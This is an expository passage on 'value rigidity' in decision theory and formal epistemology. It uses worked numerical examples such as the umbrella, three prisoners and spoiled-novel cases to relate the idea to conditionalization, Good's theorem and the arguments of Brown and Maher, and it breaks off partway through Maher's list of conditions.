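# Value rigidity: when learning leaves the utility of acts unchanged, and what that costs

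## Evidence, learning and the utility of an act

In decision theory and formal epistemology, value rigidity is a condition on how an agent rates her options when she may learn something. An agent can ask how good an act would be if it rains tomorrow, and how good it would be if it rains tomorrow and she has learned that it will. Value rigidity holds when the two answers are the same for every act open to her. Some arguments for the standard rule of belief revision depend on this condition, although it sounds trivial at first.

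### Credence and utility

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1, and a rational agent's credences obey the axioms of probability. Write p(H) for her credence in a proposition H. Her credence in H given E, written p(H | E), is the share of her credence in E that falls on cases where H is true as well:

p(H | E) = p(H ∧ E) / p(E), provided p(E) is above zero.

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. In the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, as Skyrms describes it in *The Value of Knowledge*, an act and a state of the world together determine a consequence. Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*, expresses the same idea more compactly by defining an act as a function that assigns to each possible world the utility of doing the act there.

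Take an agent who must decide tonight whether to pack an umbrella for tomorrow.

| | Heavy rain | Light rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Utility of packing the umbrella | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Utility of leaving it at home | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by credence. For packing the umbrella it is 0.1 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.2, and for leaving it at home 0 + 1.5 + 6 = 7.5. The margin is small, but as things stand she should leave it at home.

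Now let E be the proposition that it will rain tomorrow. Her credence in E is 0.4, of which heavy rain makes up a quarter and light rain three quarters. Given E, packing the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 8 = 7.5, while leaving it at home has only 0.75 × 5 = 3.75. These figures are conditional expected utilities. In general,

U(a | E) = Σ p(w | a ∧ E) · u(w),

where the sum runs over all worlds w, each world settles what the agent does as well as what the weather does, and u(w) is the utility of that world.

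The formula weights worlds by credence given both the act and E. Conditioning on the act makes no difference in the umbrella case, because packing an umbrella is no evidence about the weather. In other cases it does, and decision theorists disagree about how to handle them. Skyrms illustrates the dispute with Newcomb's problem. An experimenter has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would also take a transparent box holding $1,000. Suppose the agent has credence 0.6 that the prediction is right, whichever choice she makes. Evidential decision theory, which Skyrms traces to Richard Jeffrey, weights each state by its probability given the act. Counting utility in dollars, taking one box is then worth 600,000 and taking both is worth 401,000. Causal decision theory weights the states that the act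 cannot influence by their probability regardless of the act. The agent's choice cannot change whether the million is in the box, so taking both is worth exactly 1,000 more, whatever her credence that the million is there. The formula for U(a | E) above is evidential; a causal theorist would weight the states that the act cannot influence by credence given E alone.

### Conditionalization

On learning E, the agent needs new credences. The standard rule, conditionalization, is that her new credence in any proposition H should equal her old credence in H given E:

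p_new(H) = p(H | E).

Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, sets three conditions on conditionalizing on E: E must be the total evidence the agent receives in the interval, she must learn it with certainty, and her earlier credence in it must have been above zero. In his example, a meteorologist knows that a hurricane will hit one of four towns. Her credences are 60% for Panama City and 20% for Pensacola, both in Florida, 15% for Mobile and 5% for Biloxi. A friend then tells her that the storm has hit Florida. Her credences for Mobile and Biloxi drop to zero. Her credences for the two Florida towns summed to 80%, so her credence for Panama City rises to 60/80, or 75%, and for Pensacola to 20/80, or 25%.

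Panama City was three times as likely as Pensacola before the call, and it still is afterwards. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, calls conditionalization rigid in this sense. The credence in E goes to 1, and credences conditional on E don't change. Probability rigidity is the constancy of these conditional credences, and value rigidity extends the idea to the utilities of acts.

The rule also fits the umbrella table. If the agent learns that it will rain and conditionalizes, her credence in heavy rain rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The two acts then have expected utilities of 7.5 and 3.75, the same figures she got by supposing E, so she packs the umbrella.

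Zendejas Medina stresses that an agent's evidence comes from outside the model, and that conditionalization covers only what to believe once the agent has it. The rule does not specify what it takes to learn something.

### A proposition and the learning of it

So far the calculations have used E, the proposition the agent learns. Let L be the event that she learns E and nothing stronger, which is distinct from E. For example, if E is the proposition that it will rain tomorrow, E can be true without anyone having seen a forecast, in which case L does not occur.

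A proposition and the fact that someone has learned it are easy to confuse because they ordinarily support the same conclusions. Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, imagines a mother choosing between a green lizard and a red salamander as a pet for her son. The pet is certain to be green given that it is a lizard, and also given that someone has learned that it is a lizard. But these are different conditions, and Horowitz points out that in other cases the fact of learning could itself affect the probability. In a simple example from Zendejas Medina, the fact that it is raining gives little support to the claim that I have evidence about the weather, but the fact that my evidence includes its raining entails that claim.

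The three prisoners problem, which Martin Gardner published in 1959, shows how much the two can differ. A governor has picked one of three condemned prisoners, A, B and C, at random for a pardon, and the jailer knows which. A asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. The jailer truthfully names B. If both B and C were going to die, he would have tossed a fair coin to choose between them.

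| Who gets the pardon | Prior credence | Jailer names B | Jailer names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Let E be the proposition that B will die. E rules out a pardon for B and leaves A and C equally likely to be pardoned, so A's credence in his own pardon, given E, is (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2. Let T be the proposition that the jailer told A that B will die. Given T, A's credence in his own pardon is (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3, the same as before the conversation. This is because the jailer would have had to name B if C were to be pardoned, but would have named B only half the time if A were.

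The result depends on the probability q that the jailer names B when A has the pardon. A's credence in his own pardon, given T, is q / (1 + q). If the jailer decides by a fair coin, this is 1/3. If he names B whenever he truthfully can, q is 1 and A's credence is 1/2, the same as if A had conditioned on E. If he avoids naming B whenever he can, q is 0, and A should conclude from hearing B's name that he himself will die. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, state the general criterion, which statisticians call coarsening at random. Conditioning on E gives the same result as conditioning on having been told E exactly when the probability of being told E is the same in every possible world where E is true. The jailer can satisfy this for the answer "B" only if q = 1, and for the answer "C" only if q = 0, so A can never safely treat both answers as bare facts about who will die.

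A difference in credence can easily change the utility of an act. Someone might offer A a bet on his own pardon, for his family's benefit. The stake is 5 units of utility, and the bet returns 12 if he lives. Given E, the bet is worth 12 × 1/2 − 5 = 1, so he should take it. Given both E and T, it is worth 12 × 1/3 − 5 = −1, so he should refuse.

All of this is consistent with conditionalization. A has heard the jailer speak, so his total evidence includes T, and conditionalizing on T gives the right answer. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) traces the error in such puzzles to conditioning in the wrong sample space, one too coarse to represent how the information reached the agent. Grünwald and Halpern agree, but add that the finer space is often hard to find. For instance, the usual version of the story leaves out the coin, so A has no value for q.

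Hutchison (1999) goes further in *What Are Conditional Probabilities Conditional Upon?*, where he argues that the usual formulation of the rule is defective and that one should condition on the proposition that one has observed E. His main example is a two-child family, picked at random, that turns out to have at least one boy. Conditioning on that fact puts the probability of two boys at 1/3. But if the observer found out by meeting one of the children, picked at random, the probability is 1/2, and if an informant mentions a boy only when there is no girl to mention, it is 1. The numbers are right, but Hutchison grants that they do not directly refute the rule, since his observers also know how the information reached them. A defender can count that knowledge as part of the evidence. Whether this reply is always available depends on whether people who learn something also learn that they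 have learned it.

### Transparent evidence

Zendejas Medina calls evidence E transparent if the agent is certain in advance that she will learn E if and only if E is true, and opaque otherwise. When E is transparent, she is certain that E and L are either both true or both false, so conditioning on E is the same as conditioning on L.

Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, proves that all of an agent's possible evidence is transparent exactly when she is certain that whatever she learns is true and the propositions she might learn form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true in each possible world. These conditions imply transparency because, if E is true, every other proposition she might have learned is false, and since she learns only truths, she learns E. Pettigrew lists everyday situations that meet both conditions,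 such as stepping on digital bathroom scales or asking an expert a yes-or-no question. In the prisoner's situation, the propositions don't form a partition, because "B will die" and "C will die" are both true if A has the pardon, and A will hear only one of them.

Schoenfield doubts that rational agents must always expect their evidence to come from a partition. It doesn't seem irrational for an agent to leave open both that the strongest proposition she learns will be P and that it will be P and Q. These two propositions don't form a partition, because both can be true when she learns only P.

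Externalists go further and hold that a rational agent can learn E without becoming certain that she has learned it. Zendejas Medina explains the view with an old sceptical scenario. An agent is about to open her eyes and may have an experience as of a hand. If she does, there may be a hand in front of her, or a demon may be deceiving her. According to externalists such as Timothy Williamson, her evidence is what she comes to know by looking, which depends on what is there. She learns that she has a hand if the hand is real, but only that she has the experience if a demon is deceiving her.

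For example, suppose that beforehand she gives credence 0.5 to no experience, 0.45 to the experience with a real hand and 0.05 to the experience with a demon. The demon is in fact deceiving her, so her evidence, E, is that she has the experience. Conditionalizing on E gives her credence 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9 that the hand is real. But L, the event of learning the experience and nothing stronger, happens only when there is a demon, so her credence in a real hand given L is 0. She has undergone L but cannot tell that she has, because E is also true in the world where the hand is real and her evidence is richer.

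One can resist the example by rejecting its account of evidence. If looking gives her the same evidence in both cases, namely the experience, then she has that evidence whenever she has the experience, and that evidence is transparent after all. Zendejas Medina asks whether the usual arguments for conditionalization still work if the externalists are right. He does not try to settle whether they are, because his question requires only that opaque evidence be a serious possibility.

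### The condition

The prisoner's bet changed in value when the jailer's telling him was added to the fact that B will die. The same comparison is open for any act and any piece of evidence. Value rigidity is the condition that, for every available act, its expected utility given that E is true equals its expected utility given that E is true and the agent has learned E. As an equation:

U(a | E) = U(a | E ∧ L) for every available act a.

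## What the condition says and when it holds

"Value rigidity" is a label for this equation, modelled on "probability rigidity", not an established term. The equation compares two averages. U(a | E) is taken over every world in which the agent does a and E is true, whether or not she has learned E. U(a | E ∧ L) is taken over only those in which she has learned it, so the two can differ only because the second leaves out the worlds in which she has not.

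### Splitting the average

Let k be the agent's credence that she learns E, given that she does a and that E is true:

k = p(L | a ∧ E).

If she learns E in a world w, the weight of that world in the first average is p(w | a ∧ E) = k · p(w | a ∧ E ∧ L). If E is true in w but she doesn't learn it, the weight is (1 − k) · p(w | a ∧ E ∧ ¬L). Putting these weights into the definition of conditional expected utility gives

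U(a | E) = k · U(a | E ∧ L) + (1 − k) · U(a | E ∧ ¬L).

Subtracting U(a | E ∧ L) from both sides shows how far apart the two sides of the condition are:

U(a | E) − U(a | E ∧ L) = (1 − k) · [U(a | E ∧ ¬L) − U(a | E ∧ L)].

Since a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, the condition holds for an act exactly when k = 1 or when, if E is true, the act is equally good whether or not the agent has learned E. k must be above zero, because U(a | E ∧ L) would otherwise be undefined. The value of k can vary from act to act, because what the agent does may affect what she learns. For example, someone who spends the evening by the radio is more likely to hear the forecast.

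In the umbrella case, let E again be the proposition that it will rain tomorrow. Suppose forecasters are better at predicting heavy rain than light rain, so the probability that the agent will hear a forecast of rain is 0.9 if the rain will be heavy and 0.5 if it will be light. Given rain, the agent's credence in heavy rain is 0.25, so k = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6 for both acts.

| | Given E | Given E and L | Given E without L |
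|---|---|---|---|
| Pack the umbrella | 7.5 | 7.25 | 7.875 |
| Leave it at home | 3.75 | 3.125 | 4.6875 |

In each row, the first figure is 0.6 times the second plus 0.4 times the third. Value rigidity fails for both acts, even though the agent has no feelings about forecasts, because hearing the forecast is evidence about how hard it will rain. Her credence in heavy rain is 0.25 given E, and 0.375 given E and L. The prisoner's bet changed in value for the same kind of reason, and that change was large enough to reverse the decision. In this case, the agent should pack the umbrella either way.

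Transparent evidence always satisfies the condition. If the agent is certain that she will learn E whenever E is true, k is 1 for every act and the last column of the table contains no worlds. Transparency also requires that she learn E only if E is true, but this result doesn't depend on that requirement, because E is already supposed true on both sides of the equation.

With opaque evidence, whether the condition holds depends on the acts. In the externalists' demon case, let E be the experience of a hand. The agent learns E and nothing stronger only if the demon is deceiving her, so k is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. Suppose reaching for a glass is worth 10 if the hand is real and 0 if it isn't. Then reaching is worth 9 given E but 0 given E and L, so the condition fails. It holds for an act whose utility has nothing to do with her hand, because the two values are the same. If the hand is real, she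 learns the stronger proposition that she has a hand. She learns this exactly when it is true, so value rigidity holds for that evidence whatever the acts are.

### When knowing matters in itself

In these examples, learning E is a sign of something else that matters. In other cases, knowing E changes how well an act turns out. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2021) describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel for its suspense. She could first read a plot summary that names the villain, but this would spoil the novel and make her prefer the biography.

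Let E be the proposition that the butler did it. The novel is worth 10 to her if she doesn't know who the villain is and 4 if she does, and the biography is worth 7 either way. Suppose that, whichever book she picks, she has a 0.2 probability of coming across the summary before she starts to read.

| | Given E | Given E and L | Given E without L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the novel | 8.8 | 4 | 10 |
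| Read the biography | 7 | 7 | 7 |

She should read the novel given only that the butler did it, but the biography given that he did it and she has found out. The culprit's identity doesn't matter, since the figures would be the same for the gardener.

The size of the failure depends on both k and how much the spoiler hurts. The novel is worth 10 − 6k given E, so it beats the biography when k is below one half. If she were certain to come across the summary, both sides of the equation would be 4 and value rigidity would hold, even though knowing the villain would spoil the book just as much. So the condition can hold even when knowledge matters to the agent.

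Schwarz adapted the case from Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), which mentions a friend offering to reveal the end of a novel or the details of a surprise party. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld have a similar case about a mystery play. Suppose the play is worth 10 to someone who doesn't know the ending and 4 to someone who does, and the only alternative is an evening at home worth 2. If k is the same, value rigidity fails by as much for going to the play as it did for reading the novel. But the theatre-goer should go whether or not she knows the ending, so the failure makes no difference to what she does.

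Bradley and Steele don't count such information as free. On their definition, evidence is free only if the outcomes have the same utilities whether or not the agent learns it, and knowing the end of the novel changes those utilities directly. Meeting this requirement doesn't guarantee value rigidity. In the umbrella case, the forecast leaves the utility of every outcome unchanged, since getting wet in heavy rain is just as bad with a forecast as without one. But value rigidity still fails because the probabilities of the outcomes change.

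Knowledge can also make an act better, most importantly by helping the agent choose well later. If k is below 1, the equation fails whenever the knowledge raises or lowers the act's utility.

### Schwarz's condition (ii)

Schwarz's main subject is Good's theorem, the result that free information before a decision never lowers expected utility. In reconstructing the proof, he arrives at an assumption, labelled (ii), that is close to value rigidity. It uses what David Lewis called value-level propositions. These form a partition, and each of them settles everything that the agent ultimately cares about. Write O for such a proposition, and suppose that the agent can either look up the answer to some question before she acts, or act without looking. For an evidential decision theorist, condition (ii) is that

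p(O | look ∧ a ∧ E) = p(O | don't look ∧ a ∧ E)

for every O, every act a and every possible answer E. Schwarz paraphrases it roughly as follows: the agent is as likely to get a certain amount of utility by doing a after finding out E as by doing a when E is true and she hasn't found out. The crime novel obviously violates this. Given that she reads the novel and the butler did it, the probability of a utility of 10 is 1 if she hasn't looked and 0 if she has.

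Suppose that looking always reveals the true answer and that nothing else does. Then, given E, the agent looks exactly when L occurs, and condition (ii) implies value rigidity. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the value-level propositions, weighted by their probabilities, so equal probabilities give equal expected utilities.

The converse is false. Suppose a climber is deciding whether to climb a ridge, and let E be the proposition that the ridge is icy. If she doesn't know E, the climb is worth 6. If she does, the climb is equally likely to be thrilling, worth 8, or tense, worth 4. Staying at home is worth 5 whether or not she knows. Climbing has an expected utility of 6 either way, so value rigidity holds for both acts, whatever k is. Condition (ii) fails because knowing E changes the probability of every possible utility of the climb. Value rigidity is weaker because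 it only requires the expected utilities to agree.

This also makes it sensitive to which acts are available. Suppose a friend promises the climber a dinner worth 2 if she comes back thrilled. Climbing with this promise is worth 7 if she knows about the ice and 6 if she doesn't. If k is below 1, adding this act to her options breaks the condition. An agent who satisfied (ii) for climbing and for the promise would avoid this problem, since the probability of getting the dinner could then be the same in both cases.

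Schwarz pairs (ii) with condition (i), an assumption about the evidence itself. For an evidential theorist, condition (i) requires E to be equally probable given that the agent looks and given that she does any of the acts without looking. Value rigidity has no such requirement, because both of its sides are conditional on E. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Schwarz discusses, the agent may look into the opaque box before she chooses, and the predictor has taken her response to this offer into account. The box is unlikely to be empty given that she takes only that box without looking, but likely to be empty given that she looks, so condition (i) fails. But given that the box is empty, taking both boxes yields $1,000 and taking only the opaque box yields nothing, whether or not she has seen inside. Value rigidity therefore holds, but evidential decision theory still recommends that she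 refuse to look.

Condition (ii) is harder to interpret for a causal theorist. It concerns what would happen if the agent did a, and in principle it can matter whether one supposes the act before or after conditioning on E. Schwarz thinks the order makes little difference in normal cases. If so, the paraphrase works for both theories in those cases.

### Is reading it unspoiled a different act?

A comment under Schwarz's post offers a simple reply to the crime novel example, which is that reading the novel after seeing the summary is a different act from reading it before. Once the reader has seen the summary, she can no longer have fun finding out who did it, because she already knows. If these are two acts, neither has changed in value, and the case seems to pose no threat to value rigidity.

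We can test the reply by replacing "read the novel" with two acts, "read the novel unspoiled" and "read the novel spoiled", where "spoiled" means having learned that the butler did it. Reading it unspoiled is worth 10 given E. Given E and L, it has no expected utility, because there is no world in which she has learned who did it and reads the novel unspoiled. The right-hand side of the equation is therefore undefined for this act, so the equation doesn't become true of it. For reading the novel spoiled, k is 1 and both sides are 4. The condition now holds for every act to which it applies, but only because the descriptions of the acts already include whether L has occurred.

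The same trick works on any counterexample. One could divide the prisoner's bet into betting after the jailer has spoken and betting when he has said nothing, and that failure would disappear too. If we could always satisfy the condition this way, we would learn nothing about the agent's situation from knowing that it holds. The spoiler also still does harm under the new description. Learning who did it now removes an option worth 10 from the reader's menu instead of lowering an option's value from 10 to 4. Either way, her best remaining option is the biography, worth 7.

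Decision theory can account for the difference between the two experiences without the finer description of the act. In Savage's framework, the reader's enjoyment is part of the consequence, not the act. On Zendejas Medina's definition, too, reading the novel is a single act, with value 10 in worlds where she doesn't know the villain and 4 in worlds where she does. This also fits the choice she has at the shelf, where she can take down either book but can't choose whether she has already seen the summary.

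The reply is better suited to an earlier decision. While the summary is unopened, she can plan either to read the novel without looking or to look first and then read the novel, and she has good reason to prefer the first plan. But value rigidity concerns the utility of an act given that she has, or hasn't, learned E, so it doesn't help that she had this choice earlier.

Schwarz changes the description of the evidence rather than the acts. Before she looks, the reader's credence that she would greatly enjoy the novel is 0.8 given that the butler did it. After she reads the summary, it is close to zero. She can't have got there by conditioning on the plot alone. According to Schwarz, she also learned that she now knows the plot, and a correct model has to include this in the evidence. If the summary is her only source, the enlarged proposition, that the butler did it and that she believes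 he did, can be true only if she has learned it, so value rigidity holds for it trivially. But the plot and the enlarged proposition aren't equivalent, since reading the novel is worth 8.8 given the plot and 4 given the enlarged proposition, as the table showed. And the enlarged propositions, one for each possible plot, no longer form a partition, because all of them are false if she never looks. Schwarz thinks that they fail to form a partition in every realistic case, as long as learning an answer means conditioning on it.

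### Probability rigidity

Probability rigidity is the simplest relative of value rigidity in the literature on how beliefs and desires change. It compares an agent's credences at two times and requires that she divide her credence among the ways E could be true in the same proportions at both. Richard Bradley points out in *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007) that adopting one's old credences given E is correct exactly when probability rigidity holds and the new credence in E is 1. Value rigidity uses only the agent's old credences, because it compares two suppositions she can make before she learns anything. It requires that her acts have the same utility under both.

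An agent can easily satisfy either probability rigidity or value rigidity without the other. If the demon's victim conditionalizes on having the experience of a hand, her credences given that experience stay the same, so probability rigidity holds, but value rigidity fails for the act of reaching for the glass. If someone's evidence is transparent, value rigidity holds for all of her acts, but she can still respond to the evidence in some arbitrary way, so probability rigidity can fail.

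Bradley notes that probability rigidity is liable to fail when the way an agent learns E itself affects her attitudes. If someone learns what too much alcohol does by drinking it, or that there is a snake in the house by standing on it, beliefs unrelated to the content of what she learned may change too. He also observes that people often don't realize all that they have learned until a failure of rigidity alerts them to it. The novel reader is an example if we treat the plot as her whole evidence. Yablo goes further, arguing that an agent sometimes does better not to update rigidly, namely when learning that E is true also changes her view of how it is true.

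### Rigidity of conditional preference

Bradley extends the idea from beliefs to preferences. In his example, someone is taking wine to a dinner party. She prefers white to red on the supposition that her hosts are serving fish, and red to white on the supposition that they are serving meat. She phones them and learns that they are serving fish. She should now simply prefer white, provided that the call hasn't influenced her preferences in any other way.

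Bradley's general condition, rigidity of conditional preference, is that for any two prospects X and Y compatible with E, the agent prefers X to Y on the supposition of E after her beliefs change if and only if she did before. He proves that, under some technical assumptions, this is enough for her new beliefs and desires both to come from conditioning. The condition keeps a ranking fixed, whereas value rigidity keeps the utilities themselves fixed. But Bradley's ranking covers all prospects compatible with E, not just the available acts, which is why it can also fix the agent's conditional credences.

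The crime novel example violates this condition too. On the supposition that the butler did it, the reader prefers the novel before she sees the summary and prefers the biography afterwards. But if bad news about the weather worsens the umbrella owner's mood, and this lowers her utility by one unit whatever she does, then value rigidity fails for both of her acts but her preference between them stays the same.

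Bradley argues that conditional preferences should be rigid because supposing E already takes account of whatever difference the truth of E makes to the value of X and Y. How strongly the agent believes E should then make no further difference. He doesn't regard this as conclusive, because her credences given E might still change, and he needs a separate argument against that. The crime novel example shows how they can change without any irrationality. Believing that the butler did it lowers the probability that she will enjoy the book, so how strongly she believes it matters even on the supposition that he did it.

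Bradley's measure of conditional desire also differs from U(a | E). He takes the desirability of X given E to be the desirability of X and E together minus that of E alone, on a scale where the tautology has desirability zero. If news of a sunny day is worth 2 and news of a sunny day with a picnic is worth 9, then the picnic is worth 7 given the sun. Other decision theorists, including Jeffrey and James Joyce, don't subtract the desirability of E, so they would value the picnic at 9. U(a | E) is likewise the desirability of a and E together.

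Subtraction makes a difference when learning E is pleasant or unpleasant in itself. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, uses the same subtractive measure to define when one variable is value independent of another given a third. Applied to an act and a learning event, the definition gives

U(a | E ∧ L) − V(E ∧ L) = U(a | E) − V(E),

where V(E) is the desirability of E before it is settled which act the agent will do. If the bad forecast costs her one unit whatever she does, and makes neither act more likely than the other, it changes both terms on each side by the same amount. The act is then value independent of learning, although value rigidity fails.

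The crime novel also fails this test, and Vassend's account of value independence suggests why. In one of his examples, someone thinks the value of drinking orange juice has nothing to do with the medication she is taking. If she learns that the two interact to produce a nasty side effect, she has to revise that judgement, because she had left out a common effect that matters to her. Reading a crime novel and knowing its plot also have a common effect, since both influence the amount of suspense. The value of reading the novel therefore depends on what the reader knows, which is easy to overlook when suspense isn't mentioned.

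### Invariance

A different relative comes from a dispute about desire and belief about the good. According to the Desire-as-Belief thesis, a rational person desires a proposition A exactly to the degree that she believes A to be good. If V(A) is the desirability of A and G is the proposition that A is good, the thesis is that V(A) = p(G). David Lewis argued that this conflicts with Bayesian decision theory. His argument uses an assumption called Invariance, that the desirability of A doesn't depend on how probable A is or on whether it is true. In particular, learning A leaves it unchanged:

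V_A(A) = V(A),

where V_A is the agent's desirability function after she has learned A.

If the thesis still holds after she learns A, then V_A(A) = p(G | A). Together with Invariance, this gives p(G) = p(G | A), so A and G must be probabilistically independent. But conditionalization can destroy that independence. Suppose A and G are independent, each with probability 1/2, and she learns that at least one of them is true. The probability of G rises to 2/3, but its probability given A is still 1/2. She can't keep satisfying both Invariance and the thesis unless she stops conditionalizing.

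In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) reject Invariance and show that it is inconsistent with the standard formulation of Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. In that theory, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. A tautology is never news, so its desirability stays constant, by convention at zero. The tautology's desirability is also the probability-weighted average of V(A) and V(¬A), so V(A) must approach zero as A becomes more probable.

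For example, if the agent's credence that she will survive the day is 0.9, and survival is 10 units better than death, then V(survive) = 1 and V(die) = −9, which average to zero when weighted by her credences. If her credence in survival rises to 0.99, the values become 0.1 and −9.9. News that she will survive is worth less than before because she now expects it more strongly. Stefánsson and Bradley stress that she need not have changed her mind about which worlds are better. The difference in value between survival and death is still 10, and only the zero point has moved.

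Lewis defended Invariance by arguing that a maximally specific possibility includes a hypothesis about how good it itself would be, so an agent can value it without consulting her own opinions about what is good. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that this defence requires propositions about their own goodness, and that one can formulate the Desire-as-Belief thesis without them.

So whether Invariance holds depends largely on the scale. Schwarz distinguishes two readings of desirability given A. On one, the zero point moves to where A used to be, so the desirability of A given A is zero. On the other, which he recommends, the scale stays fixed, and A is as desirable given A as it was before. Value rigidity is stated on a fixed scale. The reader's figures of 8.8 and 4 measure the same novel on that scale, so their difference can't be due to a change of zero point.

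Even on a fixed scale, Invariance can fail for an agent who knows that she has learned something and minds having learned it. If her new credences reflect the fact that she has learned E (call this fact L), the desirability of E after learning is V(E ∧ L). Invariance then becomes V(E) = V(E ∧ L), which is the equation for value rigidity without the act.

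## Why arguments for conditionalization need the condition

An agent can plan to pack her umbrella if it will rain, but she can act on the plan only if she has learned that it will. To compare plans for rain (E), she would normally use U(a | E), which averages over all the worlds where it rains, including some where she hears no forecast and never acts on the plan. Arguments for conditionalization often move from the best plan for E to what the agent should do or believe once she has learned E, so they need a premise connecting the two, such as value rigidity.

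### From plan to action

Suppose doing a is the best plan for E. Then, for every available act b,

U(a | E) ≥ U(b | E).

By value rigidity, each side equals the utility of the same act given both E and L. Substituting gives

U(a | E ∧ L) ≥ U(b | E ∧ L),

so a is also the best act in the worlds where she would carry out the plan. To conclude that she should do a on learning E, we need one more premise, which philosophers call plan coherence: a rational agent sticks to the plan that was best for the situation she has now learned she is in. Value rigidity can't replace this premise. Both sides of the equation use her old credences, and nothing in it prevents her from dropping her plans as soon as the evidence arrives.

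Conditionalization follows if we apply this reasoning to bets. Suppose a bet on H costs x and returns 1 if H is true, and taking it is no evidence about H. Given E, the bet is worth p(H | E) − x, so the agent plans to take it if x is below p(H | E) and to refuse it if x is above. After learning E, she will take it if x is below her new credence, p_new(H). If p_new(H) differs from p(H | E), she will act against her plan whenever x is between the two. A plan-coherent agent must therefore have p_new(H) = p(H | E).

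The forecast case shows what goes wrong without value rigidity. The agent's credence in heavy rain is 0.25 given that it will rain, but 0.375 given that it will rain and she has heard the forecast. At a price of 0.3, a bet on heavy rain is worth −0.05 given E and 0.075 given E and L. The best plan for rain is to refuse the bet, but she would do better on average to accept it in the worlds where she hears the forecast. The argument therefore gives her a new credence of 0.25 if she has to stick to her plan for E, but 0.375 if she has to stick to her plan for E and L. When value rigidity holds, she doesn't have to choose between these plans.

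Value rigidity is hard to satisfy for every bet, though. For a bet on H, it requires that p(H | E) = p(H | E ∧ L). If H is L itself, the right-hand side is 1, so p(L | E) must also be 1. The agent must then be certain to learn E if E is true, which is most of what transparency requires. So assuming value rigidity instead of transparency hardly makes an argument more general if the argument uses bets on every proposition, including propositions about what the agent will learn. If the bets are only about the weather, value rigidity requires only that the agent be as likely to hear the forecast in heavy rain as in light rain. This is Grünwald and Halpern's criterion for the jailer's answers, applied to forecasts.

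### Choosing a rule in advance

Peter Brown gave an expected-utility argument for conditionalization in 1976, which Pettigrew (2012) sets out in *Bayesian epistemology III*. The agent will learn one proposition from a partition E₁, …, Eₙ and then choose an act. An updating rule specifies the credences she will adopt after learning each proposition, and she will choose whichever act has the highest expected utility by those credences. The utility of a rule in a world is the utility, in that world, of the act it leads her to choose. Brown proved that, by her old credences, no rule has a higher expected utility than conditionalization.

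The proof takes one proposition Eᵢ at a time. If she conditionalizes on Eᵢ, she chooses an act aᵢ for which

Σ p(w | Eᵢ) · u(aᵢ, w)

is as high as possible, where the sum runs over the worlds in Eᵢ and u(aᵢ, w) is the utility of doing aᵢ in w. A rival rule can only lead her to an act that scores the same or lower. Multiplying by p(Eᵢ) and adding up over the whole partition gives the theorem.

Suppose, for instance, that the umbrella owner is certain to learn tonight whether it will rain. If she conditionalizes, she will pack the umbrella on news of rain and leave it at home otherwise, with an expected utility of 0.4 × 7.5 + 0.6 × 10 = 9. Another agent with the same initial credences overreacts to news of rain by raising her credence in heavy rain to 0.5. She will pack the umbrella too, so she does just as well in this decision. But she would then also accept a bet on heavy rain at a price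 of 0.4, which by her old credences is worth 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15 given rain. If the bet is offered only on news of rain, overreacting lowers her expected utility by 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

Brown's calculation counts every world in Eᵢ, although the agent acts on Eᵢ only in those where she has learned it. This causes no error, because his agent learns Eᵢ whenever it is true. In the decomposition, k is 1, so value rigidity holds automatically. But the theorem is about choosing a rule before learning, and it doesn't show why someone who has already learned Eᵢ should care which rule she would have chosen.

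### When a belief has its own reward

Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, proves a more general theorem, and also argues that it is sometimes rational to violate conditionalization. He begins with a principle called Reflection. Let q be a credence function, meaning a complete set of credences, and let R_q be the proposition that the agent will have q at some later time. Reflection requires that, for every H,

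p(H | R_q) = q(H).

In other words, on the supposition that she will have a certain credence, she should have it now. Maher thinks rationality plainly does not require this. A sober person may be sure that she can't drive safely after ten drinks, and equally sure that after ten drinks she would think she could. She is right to disregard that future opinion.

Defenders of Reflection had replied that a bookmaker could exploit her. In Maher's version, her credence that she will get drunk tonight is one half. The bookmaker's first bet pays her 2 if she gets drunk and can't drive safely, costs her 2 if she gets drunk and can, and costs her 1 if she stays sober. By her present credences, it is worth 0.5. If she gets drunk, he offers a second bet that pays 1 if she can drive safely and costs 3 if she can't. By then she is certain that she can, so she accepts. She loses 1 in total whatever happens.

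But a sober agent can foresee the second bet, so she will turn down the first. According to Maher, the same mistake undermines David Lewis's argument that anyone who plans to violate conditionalization will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. The agent's current credences don't commit her to accepting a bet if she expects her later choices to turn it into a loss.

Maher's own view is that while Reflection is not a requirement, it is often irrational to bring about a change in one's credences that violates it. His theorem compares an act d, which might cause such a change, with an alternative d′. It has five conditions:

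- (i) Any change in the agent's credences after d′ would satisfy Reflection.
- (ii) d and d′ affect expected utility only through their influence on which later choices maximize expected utility.
- (iii) Anything she would learn about the relevant states of the world by doing d, she would also learn by doing d′.
- (iv) Neither act has any causal influence on those states.
- (v) Neither act is evidence for events that it has no tendency to cause.

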